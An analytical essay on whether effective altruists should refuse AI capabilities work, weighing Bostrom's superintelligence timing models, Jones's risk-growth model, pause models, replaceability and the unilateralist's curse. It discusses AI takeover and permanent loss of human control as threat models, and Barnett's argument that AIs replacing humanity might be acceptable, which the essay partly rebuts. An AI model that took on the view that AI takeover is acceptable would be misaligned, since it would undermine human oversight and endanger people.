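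Barnett argues in *The standard case for delaying AI* that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to settle the stars, whereas AIs that replaced humanity might settle them anyway. A strict utilitarian cares about wellbeing wherever it occurs, so she cannot assume that replacement by AIs would be as bad as the asteroid. Barnett thinks many effective altruists do assume this because they care about the human species as such, which he considers a prejudice. He still thinks that AIs killing humanity would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

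In a longer essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he explains why he expects such a future to have value. Consciousness may arise fairly easily in complicated minds, since octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious though their last common ancestor was a very simple creature. AIs that learn from human writing may pick up human ideas about what matters. And humans mostly spend their money on themselves and their families, so a future under human control might not contain much deliberate utilitarian good either.

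*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it. Nobody knows how to rule this out. Barnett replies that, given the same uncertainty, an AI civilisation could also turn out better than a human one.

A commenter who works on AI safety gave a better reply below *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. The commenter expects most of the value in the far future to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, and expects thoughtful humans to agree more with one another about what is good than with AIs that had seized power. The commenter also argued that even two civilisations trying to produce good experiences could differ a hundredfold in how much good they got from the same computers. Barnett was not persuaded that altruism would matter so much more than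 ordinary selfish happiness, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

The commenter also pointed out that if humans stay in control, they can always create AIs with better values later. I think this is the weakness in Barnett's appeal to ignorance. Even if a human future and an AI future look equally good today, humans who keep control can study the question and hand over power later if the answer favours AIs, but humans cannot take back control once they have lost it.

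Barnett's objection removes the impersonal case for preventing an AI takeover only if AI successors would be, on average, at least as valuable as a civilisation that humans direct, and he does not claim to have shown that. If an AI civilisation would be 90% as valuable, a takeover would lose only a tenth of the future's value, and a one-point cut in the risk of takeover would justify a delay of one million years instead of ten million. That is still far longer than anyone proposes. Barnett also accepts that a consistent utilitarian argument for delay is possible, for example if misaligned AIs would cause immense suffering. His objection therefore defeats the version of the argument that treats an AI takeover exactly like an asteroid strike, but only weakens a version that accounts for the value of AI successors.

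### People who may never exist

Other critics reject Bostrom's starting point. They think it is good to help people and bad to harm them, but that nobody loses anything by never being born. On this person-affecting view, the trillions of missing lives don't count as a loss. Bostrom recognized this in 2003, writing that if no one then alive would survive to enjoy the settled galaxies, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of roughly six billion lives. He called that a large disaster, but in the same range as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several.

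He added that this view gives its holders a reason to want speed if people now alive have some chance of living long enough to benefit, because ageing may kill those people first. Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and leaves the impersonal perspective for later work.

The impersonal view can require large sacrifices from people alive today. Barnett gives the example of delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years, which would let billions of people die early, to reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. He uses it against people who value the species for its own sake, but anyone who accepts Bostrom's exchange rate must accept this trade too, since a hundred years is far less than the ten million that rate allows. Many people would refuse, and I don't think they are obviously confused.

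Barnett gives weight to both perspectives, but he thinks the long-term arguments for delay are too uncertain to outweigh the gains to people alive now, partly because nobody has much idea which actions today will make the world better in millions of years. He therefore considers acceleration acceptable if it comes with adequate safety measures.

This objection defeats Bostrom's argument for anyone who gives merely possible people no weight. People who hold the person-affecting view still have reason to be cautious, because they don't want an AI to kill them, but they have to weigh that danger against deaths from ordinary causes. For anyone who gives possible people some weight, the objection only weakens the argument, and how much depends on whether a small weight multiplied by trillions of lives should decide the question.

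### From the world to one movement

Even if the case for caution survives these objections, it doesn't show that effective altruists would make the world safer by refusing to work on AI.

If the engineer with an offer from a frontier AI company lowered existential risk by one part in a billion by refusing it, her refusal would, by Bostrom's calculation, be worth a year of delay for the whole world. That would outweigh any salary. But if a more reckless engineer took the job and raised the risk by the same amount, her refusal would be just as harmful. The enormous stakes make it more important for her to know whether refusing would raise or lower the risk, but they don't help her find out.

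## Models of what delay costs people alive today

If the engineer considers only people who are already alive, delay itself becomes a harm. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If an advanced AI system could prevent those deaths, a company that brought it forward by one week would save up to about 1.2 million people. Effective altruists, who rank charities by how many lives they save, can hardly ignore that.

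The founders of Mechanize and many other supporters of faster AI accept some form of this abundance argument. AI systems that did research better than the best human scientists would find cures sooner. Bostrom imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, or killing every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy. If the systems also found a way to reverse ageing, people would have many more healthy years. If machines did most of the work, goods would be cheaper and incomes higher.

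### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may live for some months without an operation, but the danger builds up every day. The operation might kill him at once or give him many more years. Bostrom prefers this to the popular comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas nearly everyone alive today will die within a century if nothing changes.

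He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives people 40 more years on average, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that everyone's chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and stays there. Someone with that constant chance of dying lives for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

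(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula also allows life to get better or worse. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and m1 the yearly chance after a successful one. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. A person can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years without the launch and (1 − x) × q1/m1 with it, so launching is better when

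x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

If success added only 20 years of life, for a total of 60, and life got no better, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each of those 60 years were also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 67%.

Most people probably don't value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. With a level of risk aversion he takes from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. That lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%, because the gain is still so large.

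Bostrom told critics that the 97% figure means only that launching would raise life expectancy on these assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The choice also isn't really between launching now and never launching, since people could wait until launching became safer.

### How long to wait

To model waiting, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. At 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Meanwhile people keep dying at the rate m0. If p0 is the risk at the start, life expectancy is highest when the launch comes after

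t\* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)] years, where r = −ln(1 − g)

This amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). With Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk at the start | Safety improves 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
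| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| Risk at which to launch | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3% |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and safety improves moderately fast. If safety improves very quickly, a few years are enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. In the last row, where safety improves by 5% a year, people who want to maximize their life expectancy should launch despite a nearly one in three risk that everyone dies.

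Assuming that success would give people more than 1,400 years makes little difference to the result. If success made people immortal, the acceptable risk at 5% yearly progress would rise only from 32% to 33%, because it depends mainly on how fast people die compared with how fast the risk falls. One reader complained that 1,400 years was an arbitrary choice and that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases, but this is mostly wrong. A much smaller benefit would change the result more. If success gave people only 60 years, they should wait until the risk was about 11%.

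Someone who cares less about the distant future should also wait longer, because the extra centuries count for less. With a 50% risk and 5% yearly progress, a discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the delay from about 9 years to 15. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the delay shrinks to about 6 years, since impatient people want the better life soon. Even an infinitely better life would raise the acceptable risk only to about 52% in this example, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

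Bostrom credits Binder with a minimal timing model in 2021. Binder weighed AI risk against other dangers to humanity, as McAleese later did. Binder's rule is to keep waiting as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches about 1%. Replacing the 0.1% with an individual's 2.5% yearly chance of dying raises this threshold to 20%.

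So a leader who mainly wants to stay alive should launch long before it is best for humanity. Binder noticed that publishing a safety technique can therefore increase the danger. If the technique cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, such a leader may decide to launch, even though it would be better for humanity if the leader waited until the risk fell to 1%.

### What a one-year delay has to achieve

The basic tradeoff also works without a formula for safety progress. If 170,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people die each day, about 62 million die in a year, or 0.76% of those alive. Suppose that launching today has a 15% chance of killing everyone, so each person has an 85% chance of surviving it. After a year's wait, 99.24% of today's people are still alive, and waiting saves more of them if

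0.9924 × (1 − new risk) > 0.85

A year's delay is justified if it cuts the risk from about 15% to below about 14.35%, a reduction of more than about 0.65 percentage points. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research removes about one point, which would be enough to justify the delay, but a tenth of that reduction would not.

When the launch is more dangerous, a delay needs to reduce the risk by less to be worthwhile, because people who die waiting might not have survived the launch anyway. If the risk is 50%, a year's delay needs to reduce it by only about 0.4 percentage points.

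The example simplifies by assuming that success saves everyone from that day on and failure kills everyone at once. It counts a 90-year-old and a newborn equally. It leaves out the illness and poverty that survivors go through during the year of waiting, and any new dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, that might arise in that time.

But it shows that Bostrom's model has too many people dying in the first years of a delay. He turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the 0.76% that his own daily figure implies. Real death rates start low and rise with age. With 2.5% in the example above, a year's wait would have to cut the risk by a little over 2 percentage points instead of 0.65. His formula therefore makes short delays look worse than they are, and correcting this would lengthen many of the delays in the table.

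### What higher incomes are worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones studied how much risk people should accept for faster economic growth. Houlden (2024) explains the simplest version of his model in a forum summary with the same title. Society can switch on AI for as many years as it likes. While AI is on, incomes grow unusually fast, but there is a fixed chance each year that everyone dies. Switching AI off ends both the growth and the danger.

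In Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), people would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to become 50 times as rich, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. The risk in that example is 1% a year, which adds up to about one in three over 40 years. Becoming 50 times as rich in that time requires growth of about 10% a year.

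People in this model should stop when another year of growth adds less wellbeing than another year of danger takes away in expectation. With logarithmic utility, 10% growth adds about 0.1 units of wellbeing every year, however rich people already are. A 1% chance of death takes away 1% of their wellbeing in expectation. The gain and the loss are equal once they have 10 units. If they reach that point after 40 years, they have gained about 4 units, so they started with about 6.

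Jones measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a coefficient γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when the value falls faster. When γ is 2 or more, consumption can provide only limited wellbeing, and he finds that people should be quite conservative about existential risk. If γ is 2 in the example above, even unlimited wealth could add only one unit to the six that people start with. They should then switch AI off after about four and a half years, when the total risk has reached about 4%. Jones finds that the same caution applies even to a singularity, in which growth becomes explosive.

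According to *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, even fairly risk-averse people might accept a double-digit chance of extinction if AI doubled their lifespans. This is because a second million dollars would add little to a millionaire's life, while a second lifetime would double her good years. So for people who are already comfortable, the case for taking large risks with AI depends mostly on whether it would lengthen their lives.

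The same reasoning also makes safety extremely valuable to people alive today. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per person. He adds that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its output during Covid-19 to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Unlike delay, spending money on safety research doesn't make anyone wait longer for a cure.

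### When a pause does the most good

Bostrom doubts that safety research will be equally productive every year. Once AGI exists, researchers can test it directly instead of studying only weaker systems, raise its capabilities slowly and get its help with the research. He expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, then several years at the pre-AGI pace, and very little after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years between building AGI and fully deploying it.

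In some scenarios it is also better to reach AGI sooner, so that the productive research can begin. In one case where AGI would normally be five years away, the best launch date is 1.3 years away. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would let test results determine the length of the pause, launching quickly if the system kept passing and waiting longer if it kept failing. The tests in his model are crude, because a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time.

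Bostrom's plan is awkward for a norm of refusing capabilities work. If refusal by effective altruists slowed anything, it would slow the approach to AGI, which he often wants to speed up. Those who refused would also have less say over the pause he wants once the system is built, because whoever controls the system would probably decide whether to pause. But his plan works only if that developer does pause. He thinks the most attractive pause is for the leading company to use up its lead over its rivals, and he says any such lead is now only a few months. If everyone rushes to AGI and nobody pauses, they give up years of research on weaker systems and get nothing in return.

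*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives reasons to pause earlier. It models an 18-month period that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at nearly everything. It assumes a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control during this period if development continues at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper expresses this risk as a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance is a hazard of about 1.386.

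During a pause, developers make the models no stronger, but safety research continues and makes every later model less dangerous. The existing model still poses some danger while they wait. A month's pause at the start therefore has this value:

knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of waiting = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 ≈ 0.117

This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The value of each additional month falls over time and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the existing model is very dangerous, and little of the danger lies in the future, where new knowledge could reduce it.

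About 0.06% of the world's people die in an ordinary month, so a month's pause that cuts the risk by 3 points is easily worth the delay. It would still be worth it if the risk were much lower. If full speed carried a 10% risk and safety research were just as productive, a month's pause at the start would remove about 0.8 points. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The model also starts when AI automates software engineering, so the result doesn't directly apply to an earlier pause.

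The paper's conclusion about timing differs from Bostrom's mainly because it rests on different assumptions about research on weaker models. In this model, if that research is as productive as later research and all its findings stay useful, a 12-month pause works best at the start and cuts the risk by 60 points. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best pause begins at month 9.2 and cuts the risk by about 48 points. Those assumptions favour Bostrom, but a pause at the start still cuts the risk by 45 points.

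Pauses can also go wrong in ways these calculations leave out. Bostrom worries that people who pause too early and see no benefit will refuse to pause later, or that work will move to less careful developers. A short pause might turn into a permanent ban. These risks are good reasons to think carefully about who pauses and how, but they don't show that faster work today is safe.

### A hundred years for fourteen percentage points

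In a discussion on X, Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded and runs Epoch AI, considered a hypothetical 100-year delay that would reduce the risk of AI turning out badly for the world from 15% to 1%. He said he would not personally take that deal, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by the end of it. He added that he didn't think people actually face this choice.

On the person-affecting view, Bostrom's numbers support Sevilla by a wide margin, even if we assume a bad outcome kills everyone. Launching now gives people an average of 0.85 × 1,400, or 1,190, more years. Waiting gives them roughly their ordinary 40, since even today's babies would be 100 at launch. A successful launch would only need to add about seven years to the average life to match waiting, because 0.85 × 47 is about 40. If it adds none and life gets no better, Sevilla should take the deal and wait.

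The impersonal view supports the opposite conclusion. If each percentage point of risk reduction justifies a delay of ten million years, as Bostrom estimates, the safer launch would be worth a wait of 140 million years. Nearly everyone who would benefit from it would be born during the wait or afterward.

Sevilla's own position seems to lie somewhere in between. He said he would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk by a factor of 100, from 15% to 0.15%. People who will die before the launch gain almost nothing from a risk of 0.15% rather than 1%. If he would consider waiting to reach 0.15%, he presumably gives some weight to people who come later.

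Much of the EA Forum argument about Sevilla concerned a different remark, that he "selfishly" cared about AI benefiting himself, his family and his friends. He also wrote that it might matter greatly to some older relatives whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. Critics said that giving everyone's welfare equal weight was a core value of effective altruism. One compared AI work to public office, where officials may love their mothers but should not give their mothers' interests extra weight when voting on a law.

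Another commenter replied that Epoch could help Sevilla's relatives only through AI that helped everyone alive, just as a politician can improve the world for her children only by improving it for other people's children too. The critic conceded this but pointed out that age groups have different interests. Bostrom's rule supports the critic's point. If safety improves 5% a year, someone with 8 years left should accept a launch risk of about 70%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to about 23%. Anyone who thinks mostly of elderly relatives will therefore want AI sooner than is best for the average living person.

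Sevilla objected that he was being asked to pretend he didn't put the people closest to him first. He also said that supporting faster AI because it would help them was different from working at Epoch for selfish reasons, and that he had turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought Epoch did more good.

The dispute about partiality matters less than it seems, because someone who cared equally about all eight billion living people but gave no weight to possible future people would also refuse the 100-year deal. To rule out Sevilla's conclusion, effective altruists have to reject this person-affecting view as well as favouritism towards one's family.

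### Children, descendants and consent

Many readers of Bostrom's paper objected that living people care about more than their own lifespans. Parents want their children to live full lives, and most people would think it terrible if humanity ended, even painlessly and after their own deaths. One critic called it sociopathic to ignore this. Bostrom replied that people care about their parents too, and that an old person's wish to protect a grandchild may roughly cancel out a young person's wish to save a grandparent. He was also examining one moral view at a time, and said he would not endorse this one on its own.

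His reply about families is fair, but it doesn't address people's concern for humanity. A supporter of the person-affecting view argued that this concern is weak in practice, since birth rates are falling and politicians mostly argue about the living. Yet even a weak concern can change the answer a lot, because people lose little by waiting somewhat longer than the best date for themselves. One reader suggested letting people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 50% initial risk and 5% yearly progress, this extends the best delay from about 9 years to 22 and lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

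Consent is a more serious problem for the surgery comparison. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would rather keep the 40 years they have left. Delay also kills people who never agreed to it, as defenders of speed can point out, but failing to rescue someone is morally different from exposing them to a new danger. Most people would not let a doctor give a whole town a risky drug without asking, even if it raised the town's average life expectancy.

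In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to mean the expected share of the population that dies. One critic pointed out that the same arithmetic then favours killing just under 97% of people with certainty so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom and nearly everyone else would presumably reject that. An increase in average life expectancy is therefore not enough to justify a launch, and defenders of speed need to explain who may impose the risk on others.

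### Who would gain

In the models, everyone gets the longer life if the launch succeeds. Suppose instead that the treatments reach one person in ten and the others keep their ordinary 40 years. Average life expectancy after a success is then 176 years, and launching raises the average as long as the risk is below about 77%. But for the nine in ten who get no treatment, any risk lowers life expectancy. Some critics also fear that a small group would control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. Bostrom's formula doesn't account for this, because death is the worst outcome it includes.

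If the gains did reach the global poor, the case for speed would be stronger. Bostrom points out that poor people have less to lose, because their living conditions are worse and they have fewer years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. Someone who prioritizes the worst off should therefore want a somewhat earlier launch. Jones's reason for caution is also weaker for the poor, because extra income is worth far more to a family that can't afford medicine than to a rich one. But the poor could still be better off with a slow approach that shared the benefits widely than with a fast one that left them out.

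### Whether the benefits would arrive

In Jones's example, consumption rises 50-fold, far beyond anything in recent experience. SIEPR notes that real output per person in the United States doubled over the past 40 years. If today's AI tools doubled every worker's productivity, that would be a huge change, but only one of the five or six doublings his example needs. It also would not show whether AI can slow ageing, on which most of the benefit in Bostrom's model depends.

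Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could do this and does not estimate how likely it is. He expects systems just short of AGI would not lower death rates quickly, because new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. That seems right, and superintelligence might face some of the same obstacles.

Critics also complained that he gives no probability that longer lives will come without superintelligence, though he does consider the possibility. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people alive today could expect to see it. Specialised AI might help develop treatments that slow ageing, and a narrow refusal norm would mostly leave effective altruists free to build it. Successful treatments would save lives directly,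 and everyone would lose less by waiting for a safer superintelligence.

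## Reasoning about shared rules and individual choices

Suppose the engineer with the job offer concludes from these arguments that AI is moving too fast. That doesn't settle whether she should take the job, because the company may hire someone just as good next week, and then her refusal wouldn't slow AI down. It also doesn't settle whether the movement should make a rule, because a rule would cover many people, and some of their refusals would matter much more than others.

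### What one refusal changes

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined it. MacAskill once used the idea to defend people who take well-paid jobs in finance and donate much of their pay. If the bank would otherwise have hired someone else, most of the job's harm would have happened anyway, but the donations would not have.

For AI, the effect that a person has through speed is

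(days her work brings AI forward − days her replacement's work would) × value of a day

Suppose, for illustration, that a year of the engineer's work brings powerful AI forward by a hundredth of a day, or about 14 minutes, and that her replacement would achieve 90% of that. Her net effect is then a thousandth of a day. On Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, someone who welcomes faster AI could say that taking the job saves up to 170 lives. Someone who thinks a day's acceleration does as much harm as 170,000 deaths would say that taking it does as much harm as 170 deaths. Both numbers rise to 850 if the replacement would achieve only half as much as the engineer, and fall to zero if the replacement is just as good.

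So the more replaceable an engineer is, the less harm she does by taking the job and the less benefit is lost if she refuses it, in the same proportion. People on each side tend to apply this only where it helps their case. If the engineer excuses herself because somebody else would do the work, she can't also take credit for bringing cures sooner. Nor can a supporter of refusal claim that it would slow AI while reassuring patients that others will build it just as fast.

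One participant in the April 2025 argument thought the alarm about Mechanize was strange, because people start AI companies with wild ambitions all the time and most of them fail. That is a fair reason for critics to be less alarmed. But if Mechanize has a negligible chance of bringing powerful AI sooner, the same is true of abundance, which weakens Barnett's main argument for the company as well as the main argument against it.

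Replaceability doesn't reduce effects unrelated to the speed of AI progress. The engineer might donate her salary, learn skills she could later use in safety work, or persuade colleagues to test a model more carefully. One forum user argued that if effective altruists systematically avoid the leading AI companies, less safety-conscious people will take their places. This argument depends on high replaceability because it is about who does the work.

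Nobody has measured how replaceable these people are. A company with hundreds of good applicants for an ordinary post loses little when one declines, whereas a founder or a rare specialist may be hard to replace. The engineer's replacement also leaves another job, and if that job was at a rival AI company, the rival now has a vacancy. The field then has one fewer person unless somebody eventually comes in from outside AI.

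A rule has more effect than one person's refusal because each person who refuses leaves companies with fewer good candidates. A company can replace one engineer with the next name on its list, but if 500 people decline, it has to hire from much further down. The engineer could be right that refusing alone would achieve almost nothing and still have a reason to support a rule. A rule would also delay more of whatever good AI brings, so people who want AI to advance quickly have a stronger reason to oppose a rule than to object to one person's refusal.

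### The unilateralist's curse

A movement might want a shared rule even if all its members reason carefully and mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several people can do something that affects everybody, whatever the others think. In the 1850s, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England for hunting and as a reminder of home, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

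In the model, an act has a true value, and each person sees that value plus a random error of their own. Anyone whose estimate comes out above zero goes ahead. Suppose that the true value is −1, so the act is harmful, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person then acts wrongly only if her error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If ten people can act, the harm is avoided only if all ten get it right, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is

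1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%

With four people it is already about 50%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the highest estimate tends to be further above the truth when there are more people. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

Experienced bidders correct for this by bidding less than they think the prize is worth, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest an equivalent for altruists. In a version of their model where acts are as often good as bad, a person deciding alone should act whenever she estimates the act's value to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people can act, and to 1 if four can. A simpler remedy is to hold or imagine a vote and go along with the majority, even while still disagreeing. In the example with ten people, a majority would wrongly favour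 the act only about 0.2% of the time.

If the engineer is the only one among her well-informed friends who thinks her job would do good, she should probably treat that as evidence that she has overestimated its value. But this doesn't show that capabilities work is harmful, because the model simply assumes a value of −1. If the true value were +1, at least one of ten people judging separately would almost certainly be willing to act, and that would be the right result. The curse supports more caution than a person's own estimate suggests, but it falls well short of supporting a ban.

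The correction also depends on whose votes count. If only people able to do the act can vote, the result may be skewed, because some people never acquired the ability because they thought the act was harmful. For example, a poll of everyone who could found a frontier AI company would leave out the people who avoided the field out of fear. Polling only effective altruists wouldLeave out most of the people who want AI to go faster. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect. Both Mechanize and anyone who wanted to stop it would then have to persuade the general public.

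Effective altruists also tend to read the same writers, so their errors are probably not independent. If all ten people in the example always made the same errors, the chance of a wrong act would drop from 82% back to 16%, and a vote wouldn't lower it further. The curse is therefore weaker in a movement whose members think alike, and deferring to the majority helps less.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues the opposite, drawing on the original paper's concession that the historical record may favour people who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with his security clearance presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than disastrous ones. They add that past scholars may have deferred to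 authority so much that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. That seems a fair reply, but it means the case for a shared rule is weaker in a group that is already too conformist.

The same problem arises when any one person can block something. A researcher who sabotaged a training run to slow AI down would be acting on her own estimate, just as Thomas Austin did. Turning down a job is different because one refusal doesn't block anything.

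### When outsiders act anyway

These remedies work if everyone able to act follows them. Effective altruists are a small share of the people who can build AI systems, and most of the others have never heard of the rule. Extending the example shows how much difference that makes. Ten effective altruists either judge for themselves or all refuse, while a varying number of outsiders judge for themselves:

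| Outsiders able to act | Chance someone acts if the ten judge for themselves | Chance someone acts if the ten refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0% |
| 10 | 97% | 82% |
| 20 | 99% | 97% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If there are no outsiders, refusal solves the problem. With 20 outsiders, it reduces the risk by less than three percentage points, and with 50, by almost nothing.

This objection is very strong for acts that someone only has to do once. After one magazine has printed the design of a bomb, it hardly matters whether a second one does. Some AI work is like that, such as publishing a new training method that every company can copy. But most capabilities work adds to what others are doing. If 50 companies are already building AI, another one may still speed things up a little, depending on how much of its work others would have done anyway. So the presence of outsiders makes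 the curse a poor argument for effective altruists to refuse, but it doesn't show that refusing has no effect.

Scientists have sometimes solved the problem by getting nearly everyone to take part. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. A refusal norm within effective altruism would be more like a few of those laboratories stopping while the rest carried on. Such a norm might help bring about a wider agreement, but its proponents should explain how.

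### Taking part in harm that would happen anyway

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway can excuse too much. A hired killer could point out that the client would have found somebody else, and few people would think better of him. If capabilities work seriously endangers people, perhaps effective altruists should refuse to do it even if their refusal saves nobody.

*Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is the fullest treatment of this from within the movement. It starts from the fact that every career does some harm. Even a good doctor will probably make a mistake that kills someone. It therefore considers how much harm a job does and in what way, and its default advice is not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the sake of a greater good.

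Several of the reasons for refusing such a job still apply even if someone else would take it. If the work violates people's rights, the person who does it is the one violating them. A member who takes a job that others see as harmful can damage the whole movement's reputation, whereas an outsider would damage only her own. People also pick up the habits of those they work with, and others may take similar jobs after seeing a respected member do so.

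80,000 Hours also doubts that people can estimate the benefits well. When someone compares many options, she has probably overestimated the one that looks best. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but with one person making all the estimates. She should be especially careful if the harmful option would also bring her money, status or influence. She also can't be sure that only consequences matter, a view that just 24% of 931 surveyed philosophers accepted or leaned towards.

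The advice has exceptions. Oskar Schindler protected 1,200 Jewish workers by making ammunition for the Nazis, deliberately inefficiently. 80,000 Hours, roughly summarizing the philosophical literature, suggests that many people would consider serious harm permissible when the benefits are about 100 times larger. Those who care mostly about consequences might accept 10 times, and stricter people might demand more than 1,000. A factor of two to five may be enough if the harm is a side effect rather than the means to the good. Below the higher threshold, a person should also ask whether those harmed have consented and whether the arrangement exploits anyone.

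The organisation applied this to finance. It estimates that someone who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to buy malaria nets does as much good as someone who gives $4 million to random Americans. The estimates it found of the harm done by such a job range from $42,000 to about $70,000 a year, so the benefit is more than 50 times larger than the harm.

The engineer can't use this calculation without first deciding whether faster AI is good. The same $50,000 donation saves about seven lives a year. If she thinks faster AI is harmful, the earlier illustrative numbers imply that her job causes 170 deaths a year, about 24 times the number of lives her donation saves. She would have to be more than 99.5% replaceable for her donation to offset the harm. If she thinks faster AI is good, the same numbers imply that her job saves 170 lives a year even before she donates.

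Defenders of capabilities work can reply that the harm is uncertain and the intention benign. The engineer doesn't need anyone to die for her plan to succeed, so any harm would be a side effect, which is easier to justify than intended harm. But good intentions do less to show that the work is safe. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for example, realised in 1939 that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

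Uncertainty alone is a weak defence. A drunk driver will probably get home without hurting anyone, but the risk is still a reason to take away his keys. 80,000 Hours notes that its thresholds assume people know how large the harms and benefits are, and that uncertainty about them calls for more caution.

But the reply is much stronger when it says that people are also uncertain whether faster AI is harmful at all. Some people expect AI to help cure cancer, while drunk driving has no comparable benefit. If Barnett is right about AI, capabilities work belongs with jobs that only look harmful, and there is no wrongdoing to be complicit in. The argument from complicity therefore applies most strongly to people who believe the work endangers everyone and want to do it anyway, and it can't establish that Barnett is one of them.

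### A bright line or case-by-case judgement

A bright line would rule out capabilities work whatever a person's circumstances. The alternative is to let people judge each job. 80,000 Hours prefers simple rules against anything that seems seriously wrong, but also wants people to examine the details of any particular job. *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic* also favours a mixture, with general rules and common exceptions that people can compare with their own situation. Such rules would be close to a default, the second weakest of the four strengths the norm could have.

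The best argument for a bright line is that people judge their own cases badly. A frontier AI company can offer the engineer a high salary, interesting colleagues and a close view of what may be the most important technology of her lifetime. If the rule lets her make an exception for herself, she has a strong incentive to do so. A bright line settles the matter before she receives an offer.

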